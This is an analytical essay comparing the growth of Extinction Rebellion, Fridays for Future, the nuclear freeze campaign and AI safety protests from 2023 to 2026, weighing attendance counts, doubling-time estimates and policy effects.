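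The most detailed evidence on Extinction Rebellion's growth comes from *Spreading rebellion?* (Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain, 2022), a study of its local groups, or chapters. The researchers used a program to copy the details of every chapter listed on the movement's global website in June 2021, and found 1,265 chapters in 79 countries. (The paper gives 1,165 in some places, but its percentages fit the higher number.) A third of the chapters, 420, were in the United Kingdom, and more than half were within 1,000 kilometres of London.

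The website didn't say when each chapter had started, so the researchers used the date the chapter created its Facebook page. This gave an approximate start date for 86 percent of chapters. Coverage was worse outside Europe. In South America, 58 percent of chapters had no usable page. The researchers then compiled a second list, of eight major protests chosen because the movement's national chapters had described them as important, and compared the two lists.

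| Period | New chapters with a known date | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2019 | 277 | 277 |
| February to June 2019 | 369 | 646 |
| July to September 2019 | 203 | 849 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 180 | 1,029 |
| May 2020 to June 2021 | 46 | 1,075 |

New chapters clustered after the first two big protests. Activists created 10 in October 2018, the month of the launch, and 131 in November, the month of the bridge blockades. The next peak came in May 2019, just after the April protests. Gardner and colleagues conclude that these two campaigns drove the movement's spread by making it visible to people who might copy it. Many of the activists Carvalho and Gardner later interviewed in several countries said they had joined or started a chapter because of these protests.

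The timing fits this explanation but does not rule out others. The IPCC report, Monbiot's article and the launch all fell within the same month, and the school strikes were growing quickly in the spring of 2019. Organisers may also have set up Facebook pages to advertise a coming protest, in which case the page and the protest would share a cause. The other six protests on the list had no comparable effect. The number of new chapters peaked again in August 2019 with no big protest beforehand. October's action had far more arrests than April's but was followed by only a small rise. The January 2020 protests over Australia's bushfires took place in at least 27 countries and produced no surge.

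One likely reason is that Britain was running out of places without a chapter. By the summer of 2019 it had chapters from Shetland to Penzance, and for the first time activists created more in the rest of Europe than in the UK. A large protest can turn sympathisers into a new local group only where there isn't one already. The total of 1,265 covers groups that were founded and listed, regardless of how many people they had or whether they still met.

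### Who joined

Saunders and colleagues surveyed protesters in London on the first day of the April action and on three days in October. They approached people at regular intervals in the crowd, interviewed 303 of them on the spot, and handed out leaflets with a link to a longer online questionnaire, which 232 people completed. They also attended court hearings and used information the police had released to collect details of 213 people charged after the April action, about 23 percent of all those charged. For comparison, they used an earlier survey of two conventional climate marches in London in 2009 and 2010.

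| Demonstrations attended before | Extinction Rebellion, 2019 | Climate marches, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| 1 to 5 | 41% | 30% |
| 6 to 10 | 19% | 23% |
| 11 to 20 | 11% | 17% |
| More than 20 | 19% | 26% |

Extinction Rebellion recruited people with little experience of protest, but only a tenth of the crowd were beginners. Even this is surprising, since one would expect a campaign that invites arrest to attract more experienced protesters than an ordinary march. The protesters had less experience of breaking the law than of demonstrating. The researchers watched 94 people plead guilty after the April arrests, and only two had earlier convictions for protest. Those arrested in April included Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher from Pembrokeshire who had been to three demonstrations in her life and was arrested twice in two weeks.

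In other respects the recruits fit a familiar profile. About 85 percent had a degree or were studying for one, twice the national proportion, and nearly two-thirds called themselves middle class. Their average age was 41. Most were women, as in the school strikes. The police released ethnicity data for 1,143 people arrested in April, and 90 percent of them described themselves as white. More than three-quarters of those charged lived in southern England, and a third came from the West Country, with clusters in small towns such as Stroud and Totnes. Almost none of the protesters surveyed supported the governing Conservatives.

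In October, 54 percent of respondents also said they had at some point been members of Greenpeace, 47 percent of Friends of the Earth and 28 percent of CND, whose membership had peaked more than thirty years earlier. Unlike the freeze campaign, Extinction Rebellion had no churches or unions to bring it members, but it could draw on people persuaded by earlier campaigns.

The survey also shows the movement becoming more organised. Between April and October, the share of respondents who named social media as the most important way they had heard about the protest fell from 32 to 20 percent, while the share who named fellow members rose from 6 to 28 percent. In October, 85 percent belonged to a local group, and nearly a third had taken part in April. The October protesters were thus largely people the movement had already recruited, which is a sign of commitment but also fits the slower growth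 in chapters that autumn.

Only about one in seven of those who took a leaflet filled in the online questionnaire, and young people were less likely to do so. Since younger protesters tended to have less experience, the true share of beginners may be slightly higher than the survey's figure. The survey excluded under-18s.

### Fridays for Future, from one striker to millions

Fridays for Future became far larger than Extinction Rebellion, but its numbers are much less certain. It grew slowly at first. Small groups in other countries copied Greta Thunberg's strike in the autumn of 2018, and on 30 November several thousand Australian pupils walked out in the first large national strike. The best early attendance figures come from Brussels, where pupils marched every Thursday in January 2019. About 3,000 came on 10 January, 12,500 a week later and more than 30,000 the week after that. The last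 two figures are police counts, so this is a rare case of very fast growth that doesn't rest on organisers' claims.

For the first worldwide strike, on 15 March 2019, organisers claimed between 1.4 and 1.6 million participants in more than 120 countries. For the week of 20 to 27 September, their estimates ranged from 6 million to 7.6 million. Saunders and colleagues use the lower figure. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the March strike was a single day of action by pupils, while the September total covers a whole week in which adults were invited to join. The organisers' figure for 20 September alone was about 4 million, which suggests that turnout on the largest single day grew by a factor of two and a half to three in six months. Nobody independently checked the worldwide totals.

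Germany had some of the largest strikes. Organisers there claimed 300,000 people on 15 March 2019, 1.4 million on 20 September and 630,000 on 29 November. In Berlin on 20 September they claimed 270,000, while the police estimated 100,000. If organisers had exaggerated by the same ratio across the country, the German total that day would have been about 520,000, still large for a movement less than a year old there. Berlin may not be typical. The trend is more reliable than the totals themselves, because the same organisers produced all three figures, and it puts the German peak in September.

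Schools made it possible for Fridays for Future to grow this quickly. Pupils already gather in one building five days a week and know who else is going to the strike, whereas a movement of adults must find its supporters, bring them together and persuade them to give up a working day. Pupils can spread a plan through class and school chat groups in an evening, and a strike needs no venue, budget or training. Missing a morning of lessons carries a small penalty but reliably makes news, partly because head teachers and ministers argue about it. Striking on a fixed day of the week also meant that new groups could join without negotiating a date. Relying on pupils also made the movement fragile, since they have holidays and exams and eventually leave school.

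Adults in established groups helped from the beginning. Bo Thorén of Fossil Free Dalsland, a Swedish climate group, had suggested a school strike to young activists before Thunberg held hers. In Germany, the youth charity Plant-for-the-Planet managed the donations account, and before the March strike more than 20,000 scientists and scholars in the German-speaking countries signed a statement supporting the pupils' demands. For September, the climate organisation 350.org ran the international website where people registered local events, and the head of Verdi, a German services union with about two million members, urged members to take part. Organisations with staff and mailing lists therefore contributed to the jump between March and September.

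### What governments did

On 1 May 2019, less than a week after the April occupation ended, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. This met part of Extinction Rebellion's first demand and is the clearest case of a quick response. But the motion came from the Labour opposition, passed without a vote and did not bind the government. Bristol's city council had declared an emergency the previous November, dozens of other councils had followed, and the Scottish and Welsh governments had done so that week. The protests probably explain the timing of Parliament's motion, but not why the idea was already popular with councils, some of which acted within weeks of Extinction Rebellion's launch.

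The net zero law mattered much more. In June 2019 the government raised the 2050 target in the Climate Change Act of 2008 from an 80 percent cut in Britain's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. On 15 October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch, ministers had asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to review the target in response to the IPCC report and the Paris Agreement, although campaigners often credit the protests for the change. The committee recommended the new target on 2 May 2019, and Theresa May, who was about to leave office as prime minister and wanted a legacy, accepted it. Protest may have made it easier for her to act quickly and for Parliament to agree. Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025.

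Parliament's climate assembly was also a weaker version of what the group wanted. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it in June 2019, and 108 randomly selected people met over six weekends in early 2020. They discussed how to reach net zero by 2050, not whether to reach it sooner, and their recommendations were advisory. Extinction Rebellion had made citizens' assemblies much better known, but Ireland's had already considered climate policy in 2017, and two Commons committees had used one on social care in 2018.

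In an article written after all three decisions, the BBC judged that Extinction Rebellion had raised awareness but had not yet achieved any concrete policy change. That is too harsh if a change in the timing of a policy counts. Carvalho and Gardner are more generous, listing emergency declarations by the UK, Ireland, France, Canada and New Zealand "in the wake" of the movement's activities. That phrase doesn't establish that the movement caused the declarations, and most of them required little of governments.

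Germany's coalition government agreed on a climate package on 20 September 2019, the day of the largest strike. The government promised about €54 billion of measures by 2023 and a carbon price on heating and transport fuels, starting at €10 a tonne in 2021. Fridays for Future had asked for €180 a tonne and called the package a failure. In December the government raised the starting price to €25 after negotiations with the upper house, where the Greens had influence through state governments.

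Angela Merkel, the chancellor, acknowledged that the young protesters had put pressure on the government, but it also faced other pressures that were just as concrete. The governing parties had promised a climate law in their 2018 coalition agreement, Germany was going to miss its 2020 target, and under EU rules it faced large bills for excess emissions from transport and buildings. The Greens had also doubled their vote in the European elections that May, and the strikes may have contributed to that. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled, in cases brought partly by young activists, that the new climate law left too much of the burden to future generations. The government tightened its targets within weeks, which the strikes had not got it to do.

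### Quarrels, the pandemic and a change of tactics

Extinction Rebellion's members began to disagree about tactics while the movement was still growing. In the summer of 2019 some activists threatened to leave over a plan to shut Heathrow Airport with drones. The most damaging action came on 17 October, when protesters climbed onto a train at Canning Town station, in a working-class part of east London, during the morning rush hour. Commuters dragged them down and attacked them. According to Novara Media's *Why I Was Wrong to Write Off Extinction Rebellion in 2018* (2021), only a tiny faction of the group endorsed the action. Nobody could stop the action because of the loose structure that had let the movement spread. The British organisation sidelined Hallam soon afterwards over remarks about the Holocaust, and in early 2020 it adopted a strategy of targeting disruption more carefully and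 cooperating with other movements.

Extinction Rebellion in Britain paused most of its physical protests in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, and almost no new chapters formed. The pandemic was not the only cause of the slowdown, because the number of new chapters had been falling since November 2019. When the group returned in September 2020, it blocked the printing presses of several newspapers and was widely condemned. Prospect's *A hostile government, dwindling funds, and activist exhaustion* (2020) described a group short of money, energy and public attention. Police made 508 arrests during the group's next two-week London protest, in August and September 2021, according to the Greater London Authority's *Extinction Rebellion 2021 protest arrests* (2021). That was less than a third of the October 2019 figure.

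The pandemic affected the school strikes more directly, because pupils could not strike from schools that were closed. Fridays for Future moved its worldwide strike of April 2020 online. When German pupils returned to the streets that September, organisers claimed about 200,000 people, a seventh of the total they had claimed a year earlier. They had limited numbers at the events and asked people to keep their distance. In September 2021, two days before a federal election, they claimed 620,000. The German movement therefore recovered much of its strength but did not return to its peak.

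Some of Extinction Rebellion's founders and activists had left for smaller groups willing to be more disruptive, including Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil. Extinction Rebellion itself moved away from disruption. On 31 December 2022 it announced that it would "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks", and the following April it held a lawful four-day gathering outside Parliament called the Big One. Organisers claimed that about 60,000 people attended. The Guardian comment article *Can Extinction Rebellion really be the new centre ground of the climate* (2023) took this shift as a sign that the movement had learned from its mistakes. Carvalho and Gardner cite a study of British newspapers which found that the change did not bring friendlier coverage.

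By May 2024 the movement's website listed 230 chapters in the UK, down from 420 in 2021. Carvalho and Gardner suspect the organisers had removed inactive groups from the list. If so, many of the missing chapters had probably stopped meeting well before 2024, and the 2021 total already overstated the number still active.

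## Records of AI safety activism, 2023 to 2026

Most attendance figures for AI safety protests come from the organisers or from people who marched. The early figures are fairly trustworthy, because one person could count everybody present. Attendance figures became harder to interpret in 2026, when crowds grew too large for one person to count and campaigners with other complaints about AI joined the marches.

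### The protests in order

Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI UK's first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, described it to Foot as a two-person protest. By October, PauseAI had announced protests in seven places in six countries for a single Saturday. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a notice posted the day before, called on supporters from San Francisco to Melbourne to join.

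About 20 people attended each of the London protests in November 2023 and May 2024, according to a reader called Michael, who commented on Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a progress report and appeal for funds. Miller replied that the comments were "basically valid". A London protest in February 2025, one of several that PauseAI held around the world before an AI summit in Paris, was unusually small. Miller explains that he was busy and put far less work into it, and that attendance always depends heavily on the work organisers do. If so, turnout reflects organisers' effort as well as public concern.

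In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind. Michael's estimate is closer to 75, out of more than 100 who had signed up, while Transformer reported a few dozen. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever. The protest closed PauseCon, the group's first conference, which had brought 50 to 60 volunteers to London, some from abroad, so much of the crowd may have been committed activists who were already in town. Miller recommends pairing a protest with a conference, because people sign up more readily for a conference and organisers can then invite them to the protest as well.

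The London march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger. A press release from PauseAI (2026) that day gave "more than 300". Miller later used 300 but called it highly uncertain, because the whole crowd wasn't visible from any point on the route. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers everyone who came during the day. One marcher wrote of a few hundred people in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. A media volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands", which is far above the organisers' own figures and almost certainly wrong.

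Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a blog post by one of the speakers, suggests a crowd of about 150. Campbell (2026) said "dozens" in a local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. The same group marched again on 11 July, and Sloan, who took part, estimated that crowd in the low hundreds. In September it rallied outside Dreamforce, a large software conference, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

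Irreplaceable's walkout of 20 October took place in 50 cities and campuses. About two dozen people took part at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn as many, the national total would have been about 1,200. But San Francisco may not have been typical, since a crowd can gather more easily on a campus than in an office district on a Tuesday.

PauseAI UK held its March Against AI Extinction in London on 21 November, having predicted that it would be the world's largest AI safety demonstration by a substantial margin. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, published on the small website Auton AI News, reports around 1,000 protesters but does not say who counted them. Mills also reports that "hundreds" joined the March Against the Machines, which Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised, on 5 December. Both figures are less well supported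 than those for February, when several attendees gave separate estimates.

| Date | Place and organiser | Attendance | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first protest | London, PauseAI | 2 | Miller, one of the two |
| November 2023 and May 2024 | London, PauseAI | about 20 each | Michael, accepted by Miller |
| June 2025 | London, PauseAI | a few dozen to 75 | Transformer (low), Michael (high) |
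| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | 300 at peak; 500 over the day | PauseAI UK; Pull the Plug |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | "dozens" to about 150 | Campbell (low), a speaker (high) |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | low hundreds | Sloan, a marcher |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, Irreplaceable | about two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | about 1,000 | Mills, no counter named |
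| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | hundreds | Mills, no counter named |

### Does attendance double every seven months?

Soon after the February march, Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months. He expected improvements in AI to sustain this growth. In his model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and these amounts follow a bell curve. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry, and PauseAI's job is to give them something useful to do.

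The model gives a reason to expect growth but not a fixed doubling time. If evidence builds steadily, the number of worried people on a bell curve grows by a large percentage at first and by a smaller percentage each month after that. The doubling time can stay constant only if evidence arrives faster and faster. Miller assumes that AI's abilities are growing exponentially, but people may not become convinced at the same rate.

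Michael objected mainly to the last figure in the series. PauseAI and Pull the Plug had recruited for the February march through separate sign-up pages, and Miller had written that the two groups were there in equal numbers. On that basis, only about 150 of the 300 marchers had come to ask for a pause. Michael's revised series was 20, 20, 40 and 150 over about two and a half years, which did not look clearly exponential. The 40 is odd, since a few lines earlier Michael had estimated that about 75 people attended the June 2025 protest.

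The estimated doubling time depends on the last figure used. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, 27 months later, gives a doubling time of 27 × ln 2 / ln 15, or 6.9 months, almost exactly Miller's figure. With 150 in place of 300, the doubling time is 9.3 months. Still using 150 but counting from May 2024, when the turnout was also about 20, gives 7.2 months. Any of these would be fast growth, but none of them shows that the rate was constant, and there was no growth in the first six months of the series.

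Miller replied that he had not meant seven months as a precise figure. His point was that the protests were growing and the growth was speeding up. He agreed that 300 might overstate the trend but thought 150 was a little low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug (Michael counted 227) and many marchers supported both groups.

PauseAI UK's plans depend on continued growth. In one of the two scenarios in Miller's report, protests double in size every seven months until an AI catastrophe alarms the public. A million people then march through Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. Without the catastrophe, a crowd of 300 would need almost 12 doublings, or nearly seven years, to reach a million. Michael calculated that the trend would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the catastrophe would have to increase the crowd a hundredfold.

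Michael then put the probability of the scenario at 0.5 percent by multiplying three guesses: a 50 percent chance that the trend would continue, a 10 percent chance of a suitable catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that the government would act on the protest. Miller guessed 30 percent for the catastrophe and objected that the last two events were not independent, since a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster. Multiplying is still correct if the last number is the chance of action given that the disaster and the protest have happened, so the real disagreement is over its size. If it were 50 percent, Miller's figure for a catastrophe would raise the total to 7.5 percent, fifteen times Michael's estimate.

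A crowd that doubled every seven months from 300 in February would have reached about 710 by 21 November. The reported turnout of 1,000 exceeded both that figure and Miller's narrower aim of a protest at least twice the size of February's. But PauseAI UK had gained a very large number of supporters in September, so the November turnout is poor evidence that the earlier trend had continued.

### Volunteers and money before the surge

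In September 2025, PauseAI had 600 members, though the term was not defined, and chapters in 13 countries. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes reported an "organised presence" in more than 15 countries, and 12 national groups had taken part in the first campaign PauseAI coordinated between them. The two country counts use different terms, but they suggest that PauseAI was spreading to new countries slowly while its London protests were growing fast.

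Miller's figures for Britain are more useful because he says what the volunteers do. In the spring of 2026, about 20 people each worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event or take an action when asked. The group had about one regular organiser for every 15 people on the February march. Its staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year.

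Miller's other scenario has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 lobbying each member of Parliament (MP), though 20 for each of the 650 MPs would take 13,000. He gave PauseAI UK a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, or about 50 percent if it had ten staff. He also lowered the threshold for a dedicated volunteer to five hours a month, including time at events. Even starting from the wider group of 100, PauseAI UK would need between six and seven doublings, which would take almost four years if each took seven months.

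PauseAI's funding was short-term. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, allowed it to advertise four paid positions in September 2025. PauseAI's international body could pay for the British group only until the end of June 2026, and its own funds were due to run out in October. The largest influx of supporters in its history came a few weeks before that date.

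### The sign-ups of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. The article does not say what signing up involved, and nothing suggests that these people paid dues or gave time, so they count as supporters. Comparing their number with the 600 members of a year earlier would therefore not measure PauseAI's growth.

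Several news stories set off the surge, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and reports of AI agents hacking companies. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Foot's article describes the warning as a 10 percent chance by the end of the decade, which was about four years away. New supporters may have heard either version before joining.

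The sign-ups began before PauseAI UK's protest at Downing Street, so the protest cannot have caused them, although three years of campaigning had given worried people an organisation to find. (Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September and IBTimes UK to the following day.) Miller had predicted something like this in the spring. He wrote that progress in AI would drive PauseAI's growth and that its focus on future risks would bring in people who became concerned about them. Extinction Rebellion's surges in 2018 and 2019 had followed its own protests much more closely.

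Da Rui and Fournes had also planned for a sudden influx. They borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who use it for a burst of participation far beyond a movement's usual base. Such a moment opens a brief political opportunity, and da Rui and Fournes argue that only an existing movement can use it. The November march is a first, rough indication of how well PauseAI UK handled its influx. "Tens of thousands" must mean at least 20,000, so even if all 1,000 marchers had joined in September, at most one in 20 new supporters marched. The march was still more than three times the size of February's.

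### Climate organisers and mixed crowds

People from the climate movement founded or now lead several of the newer AI groups, including Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable. During 2026, climate organisations began to take part in their own name. Global Action Plan, an environmental group, supported the February march in London and coordinated several demonstrations against data centres elsewhere in Britain that weekend. Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies and has links to Roger Hallam of Extinction Rebellion, was another partner. Extinction Rebellion had a media volunteer on the February march and was a co-organiser by December.

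The organisers also adopted some of Extinction Rebellion's methods. After both the February and December marches, they held an assembly where people discussed AI in small groups. The December assembly was to consider the results of what Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. These post-march assemblies were not citizens' assemblies of the kind Extinction Rebellion demanded, because participants were not randomly selected. Pull the Plug also offered pay-what-you-can buses and held a placard-making evening.

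These marches have not used mass arrest, the tactic that made Extinction Rebellion famous. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon on 5 December. A few individuals have taken greater personal risks by going on hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had previously gone on hunger strike over the climate, held one outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, started another outside Google DeepMind in London that week, and Denys Sheremet flew from Amsterdam to join him. PauseAI said that it respected the three but had not organised their action. Trazzi later organised the Stop the AI Race march of March 2026.

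These alliances bring in people and experience, but they make it hard to know how many marchers are worried about an AI catastrophe. "We do not agree on everything," Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told the crowd in February. Transformer's reporter often heard about data centres and water use, and met illustrators who feared for their livelihoods as well as a computer scientist worried about extinction. One marcher disliked the speakers' "doomer" rhetoric (*Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*). Another, who had come out of concern about extinction, thought the speeches were mostly generic complaints about big technology companies.

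Estimates of how the February crowd split between PauseAI and Pull the Plug differ a lot. PauseAI UK estimated an even split, though Miller later leaned towards a larger share for PauseAI. One marcher guessed from the sign-up pages that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. At one table in the assembly afterwards, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. If the crowd was 300, PauseAI brought between 75 and a little over 150 people. The lower figure is no more than Michael's estimate for the June 2025 protest, and if it is right, the apparent growth between the two events would have come entirely from Pull the Plug's supporters.

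The March protest in San Francisco gives a cleaner count of AI safety activists. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of the speakers, estimates that most of the 150 or so marchers believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone. Most people with that view had stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. Leaflets and publicity seemed to have brought in almost nobody, since virtually everyone knew someone else who was going. Recruiting through friends can fill a first march, but the organisers will eventually run out of friends who agree with them. By October, AI safety activism was harder to separate from other opposition to AI in San Francisco too. KQED photographed an organiser from Stop the AI Race speaking at Irreplaceable's rally, where one of the signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

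Turnout at events like the December march in London reveals little about people's motives. Pull The Plug's sign-up form asked people which bloc they wanted to join and offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union, student and "other". Someone who came because of extinction had to choose "other" or an unrelated bloc. The November march had extinction in its name, so its turnout of 1,000, if the figure is right, is the best available measure of how many people will turn out in one city over catastrophic risk.

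On Mills's figures, the march with the narrower message was also the larger, which is the opposite of what campaigners who favour broad coalitions usually expect. The comparison is unfair because PauseAI UK had tens of thousands of new supporters to invite, while Pull the Plug was asking Londoners to march again only two weeks later. Still, the turnout is some evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is too remote a concern to draw a large crowd.

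### What officials did

British politicians have given AI safety activists a good deal of attention but very little legislation. After the June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind, PauseAI UK wrote an open letter accusing Google of breaking its public safety commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test it. More than 60 politicians from over ten parties signed the letter, and Time magazine covered it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller points out this sequence, but Google may have had its own reasons for the decision, and the press coverage probably worried it more than the protest, which drew a few dozen people.

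In December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, which cannot pass laws. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, helped to organise it and sent every MP a memo. Miller believes three of the speakers, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used the group's notes. Mohamed later put forward one of the group's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting important services from cyberattack. Lake stayed in touch with the group but did not put forward any of its amendments.

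This amendment is the clearest case of activists influencing a legislative text, since PauseAI UK drafted it and an MP tabled it. But the influence came through drafting and personal contact, and the protests played no visible part. The aims were also modest compared with a pause. One change the group sought would create a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Its other lobbying included a screening in Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill, which drew only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

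PauseAI also mentions an American success in its 2025 newsletter. Its volunteers "and others" had contacted senators about a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1. The margin makes it unlikely that PauseAI's messages were decisive. State officials from both parties had also opposed the plan because it would have taken away their powers.

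Anthropic gave the response that came closest to a protest's demand. Shortly before Stop the AI Race's July march for a conditional pause, the company's in-house institute wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Sloan saw the spirit of the marchers' demand in this statement, but it was a conditional expectation, and the marchers wanted a public commitment from a chief executive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said before the February march in London that he would support a pause in principle.

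In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported this on 12 September, at least three days before PauseAI UK's protest at Downing Street, so the protest cannot have prompted their appeal. Earlier lobbying may have made some of the MPs and peers more willing to speak up. Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, later said that the government was "ready to work with international partners" on public safety and national security, but Foot reports no promise of a pause or a bill.

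## The growth curves set side by side

### Crowds at the same age

AI safety activism is far smaller than any of the three benchmark movements was at the same age. The table gives each movement's largest crowds in a single city, using the counts from the three previous sections. The last column divides attendance by the country's population so that American and British rallies can be compared.

| Movement and start date | Protest | Months since start | Attendance | Per million residents |
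|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, April 1980 | New York, June 1982 | 26 | 500,000 to 750,000 | 2,200 to 3,200 |
| Extinction Rebellion, October 2018 | London, November 2018 | under 1 | more than 6,000 | 90 |
| Extinction Rebellion | London, October 2019 | 11 | up to 20,000 | 300 |
| Extinction Rebellion | London, April 2023 | 54 | 60,000 over four days | 880 |
| Fridays for Future, August 2018 | Berlin, September 2019 | 13 | 100,000 to 270,000 | 1,200 to 3,300 |
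| AI safety activism, May 2023 | San Francisco, July 2026 | 38 | low hundreds | less than 1 |
| AI safety activism | London, November 2026 | 42 | about 1,000 | 14 |

The table includes Berlin because both the police and the organisers gave estimates. Organisers of the Montreal strike a week later claimed about half a million people, so Berlin's 270,000 is not the highest figure given for a school strike in one city.

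The freeze movement was 26 months old when it held its Central Park rally. When PauseAI reached that age, in the summer of 2025, the largest AI safety protest had drawn no more than about 75 people. Adjusted for population, the freeze rally was about 2,000 times larger. PauseAI's London protests were drawing about 20 people after 11 months. Extinction Rebellion may have drawn 20,000 to London at the same age, in October 2019, which would be about a thousand times as many. Its launch drew as many people as PauseAI UK's biggest march did after three and a half years.

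Counting errors cannot explain gaps this wide. Even if the New York rally had drawn only 73,000 people, the number who could stand loosely on the Great Lawn, that would be 315 per million Americans, more than 20 times the British rate of November 2026. The rates in the last column are not fully comparable, though, because people travelled across the United States for the 1982 rally, whereas the Berlin march was one of hundreds in Germany that day and drew only part of the national turnout.

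AI safety activism does better on recent trend, having drawn its largest crowd at 42 months. At that age the freeze campaign was declining and the school strikes had passed their peak. Extinction Rebellion's arrests and new chapters had also fallen, although its organisers claimed their largest attendance a year later. AI safety activism may simply take longer to become large, but none of the three benchmarks took this long, so they can't be used to predict what happens next.

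Fridays for Future's organisers claimed that about 4 million people joined protests worldwide on 20 September 2019, or roughly 520 in every million people on Earth. The nearest AI equivalents are PauseAI's protests in seven places in October 2023 and Irreplaceable's walkout three years later. The walkout may have involved about 1,200 people across the United States.

### The doubling time between two London marches

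The London marches of 28 February and 21 November 2026 were 8.7 months apart. Growth from A people to 1,000 over that time gives a doubling time of 8.7 × ln 2 / ln(1,000/A) months, and there are three candidates for A:

- 150, PauseAI's half of the February crowd, gives a doubling time of 3.2 months.
- 300, the peak attendance, gives 5.0 months.
- 500, Pull the Plug's figure for the whole day, gives 8.7 months, because the crowd exactly doubled.

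Which February figure to use depends on what the 1,000 people in November represent. If they all came to demand a pause, the fair comparison is the 150 who did so in February. If 1,000 is everyone who turned up during the day, the right figure is 500. Miller writes in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK* that the group's numbers tend to reflect the most people present at any one time. Mills cites PauseAI as describing the November march as its largest yet, so the 1,000 estimate may also have come from PauseAI. In that case, 300 is the best match and five months is the best estimate, but anything from three to nine months is possible.

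These calculations don't show that growth was exponential, because an exponential curve can pass through any two positive numbers. A straight line also fits the rise from 300 to 1,000, at 80 people a month. After another 8.7 months, in mid-August 2027, the straight line would reach 1,700 and the exponential curve about 3,300. September's news may instead have caused a single jump, in which case the next march might draw 1,000 again. Testing for exponential growth takes at least three comparable counts, preferably many more.

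The June 2025 protest, about eight months before the February march, provides a rough third count of 60 to 75 people. If the February march drew 300 people, the doubling time was three to four months before it and five months after it, so growth slowed. If it drew 150, the doubling time was six to eight months before it and about three months after it, so growth sped up. We therefore can't tell from these counts whether growth was accelerating, as Miller believes.

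London is also a favorable case for the movement. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that the city has more PauseAI members than any other and has consistently held the largest protests. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew up to about 150 people in March and the low hundreds in July. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut in November. These protests are a poor measure of growth because different groups held them on different occasions, but they show no sign of crowds doubling every five months.

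A doubling time of five months would be respectable by the standards of the older movements. By the organisers' figures, turnout on Fridays for Future's largest worldwide day of action doubled every four to five months between March and September 2019. The school strikes were growing at that rate with millions of participants, while PauseAI UK had only hundreds. The early marches in Brussels, which are the most similar events, grew tenfold in two weeks.

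### What other start dates do to the verdict

AI safety activism looks very slow when counted from May 2023. If the count starts instead with PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September 2026, the November march came less than three months in. At the same stage, Extinction Rebellion had already put more than 6,000 people on London's bridges, but Fridays for Future consisted of Thunberg and small groups of imitators, and the freeze campaign had not yet won a vote. By this count, AI safety activism ranks second of the four movements.

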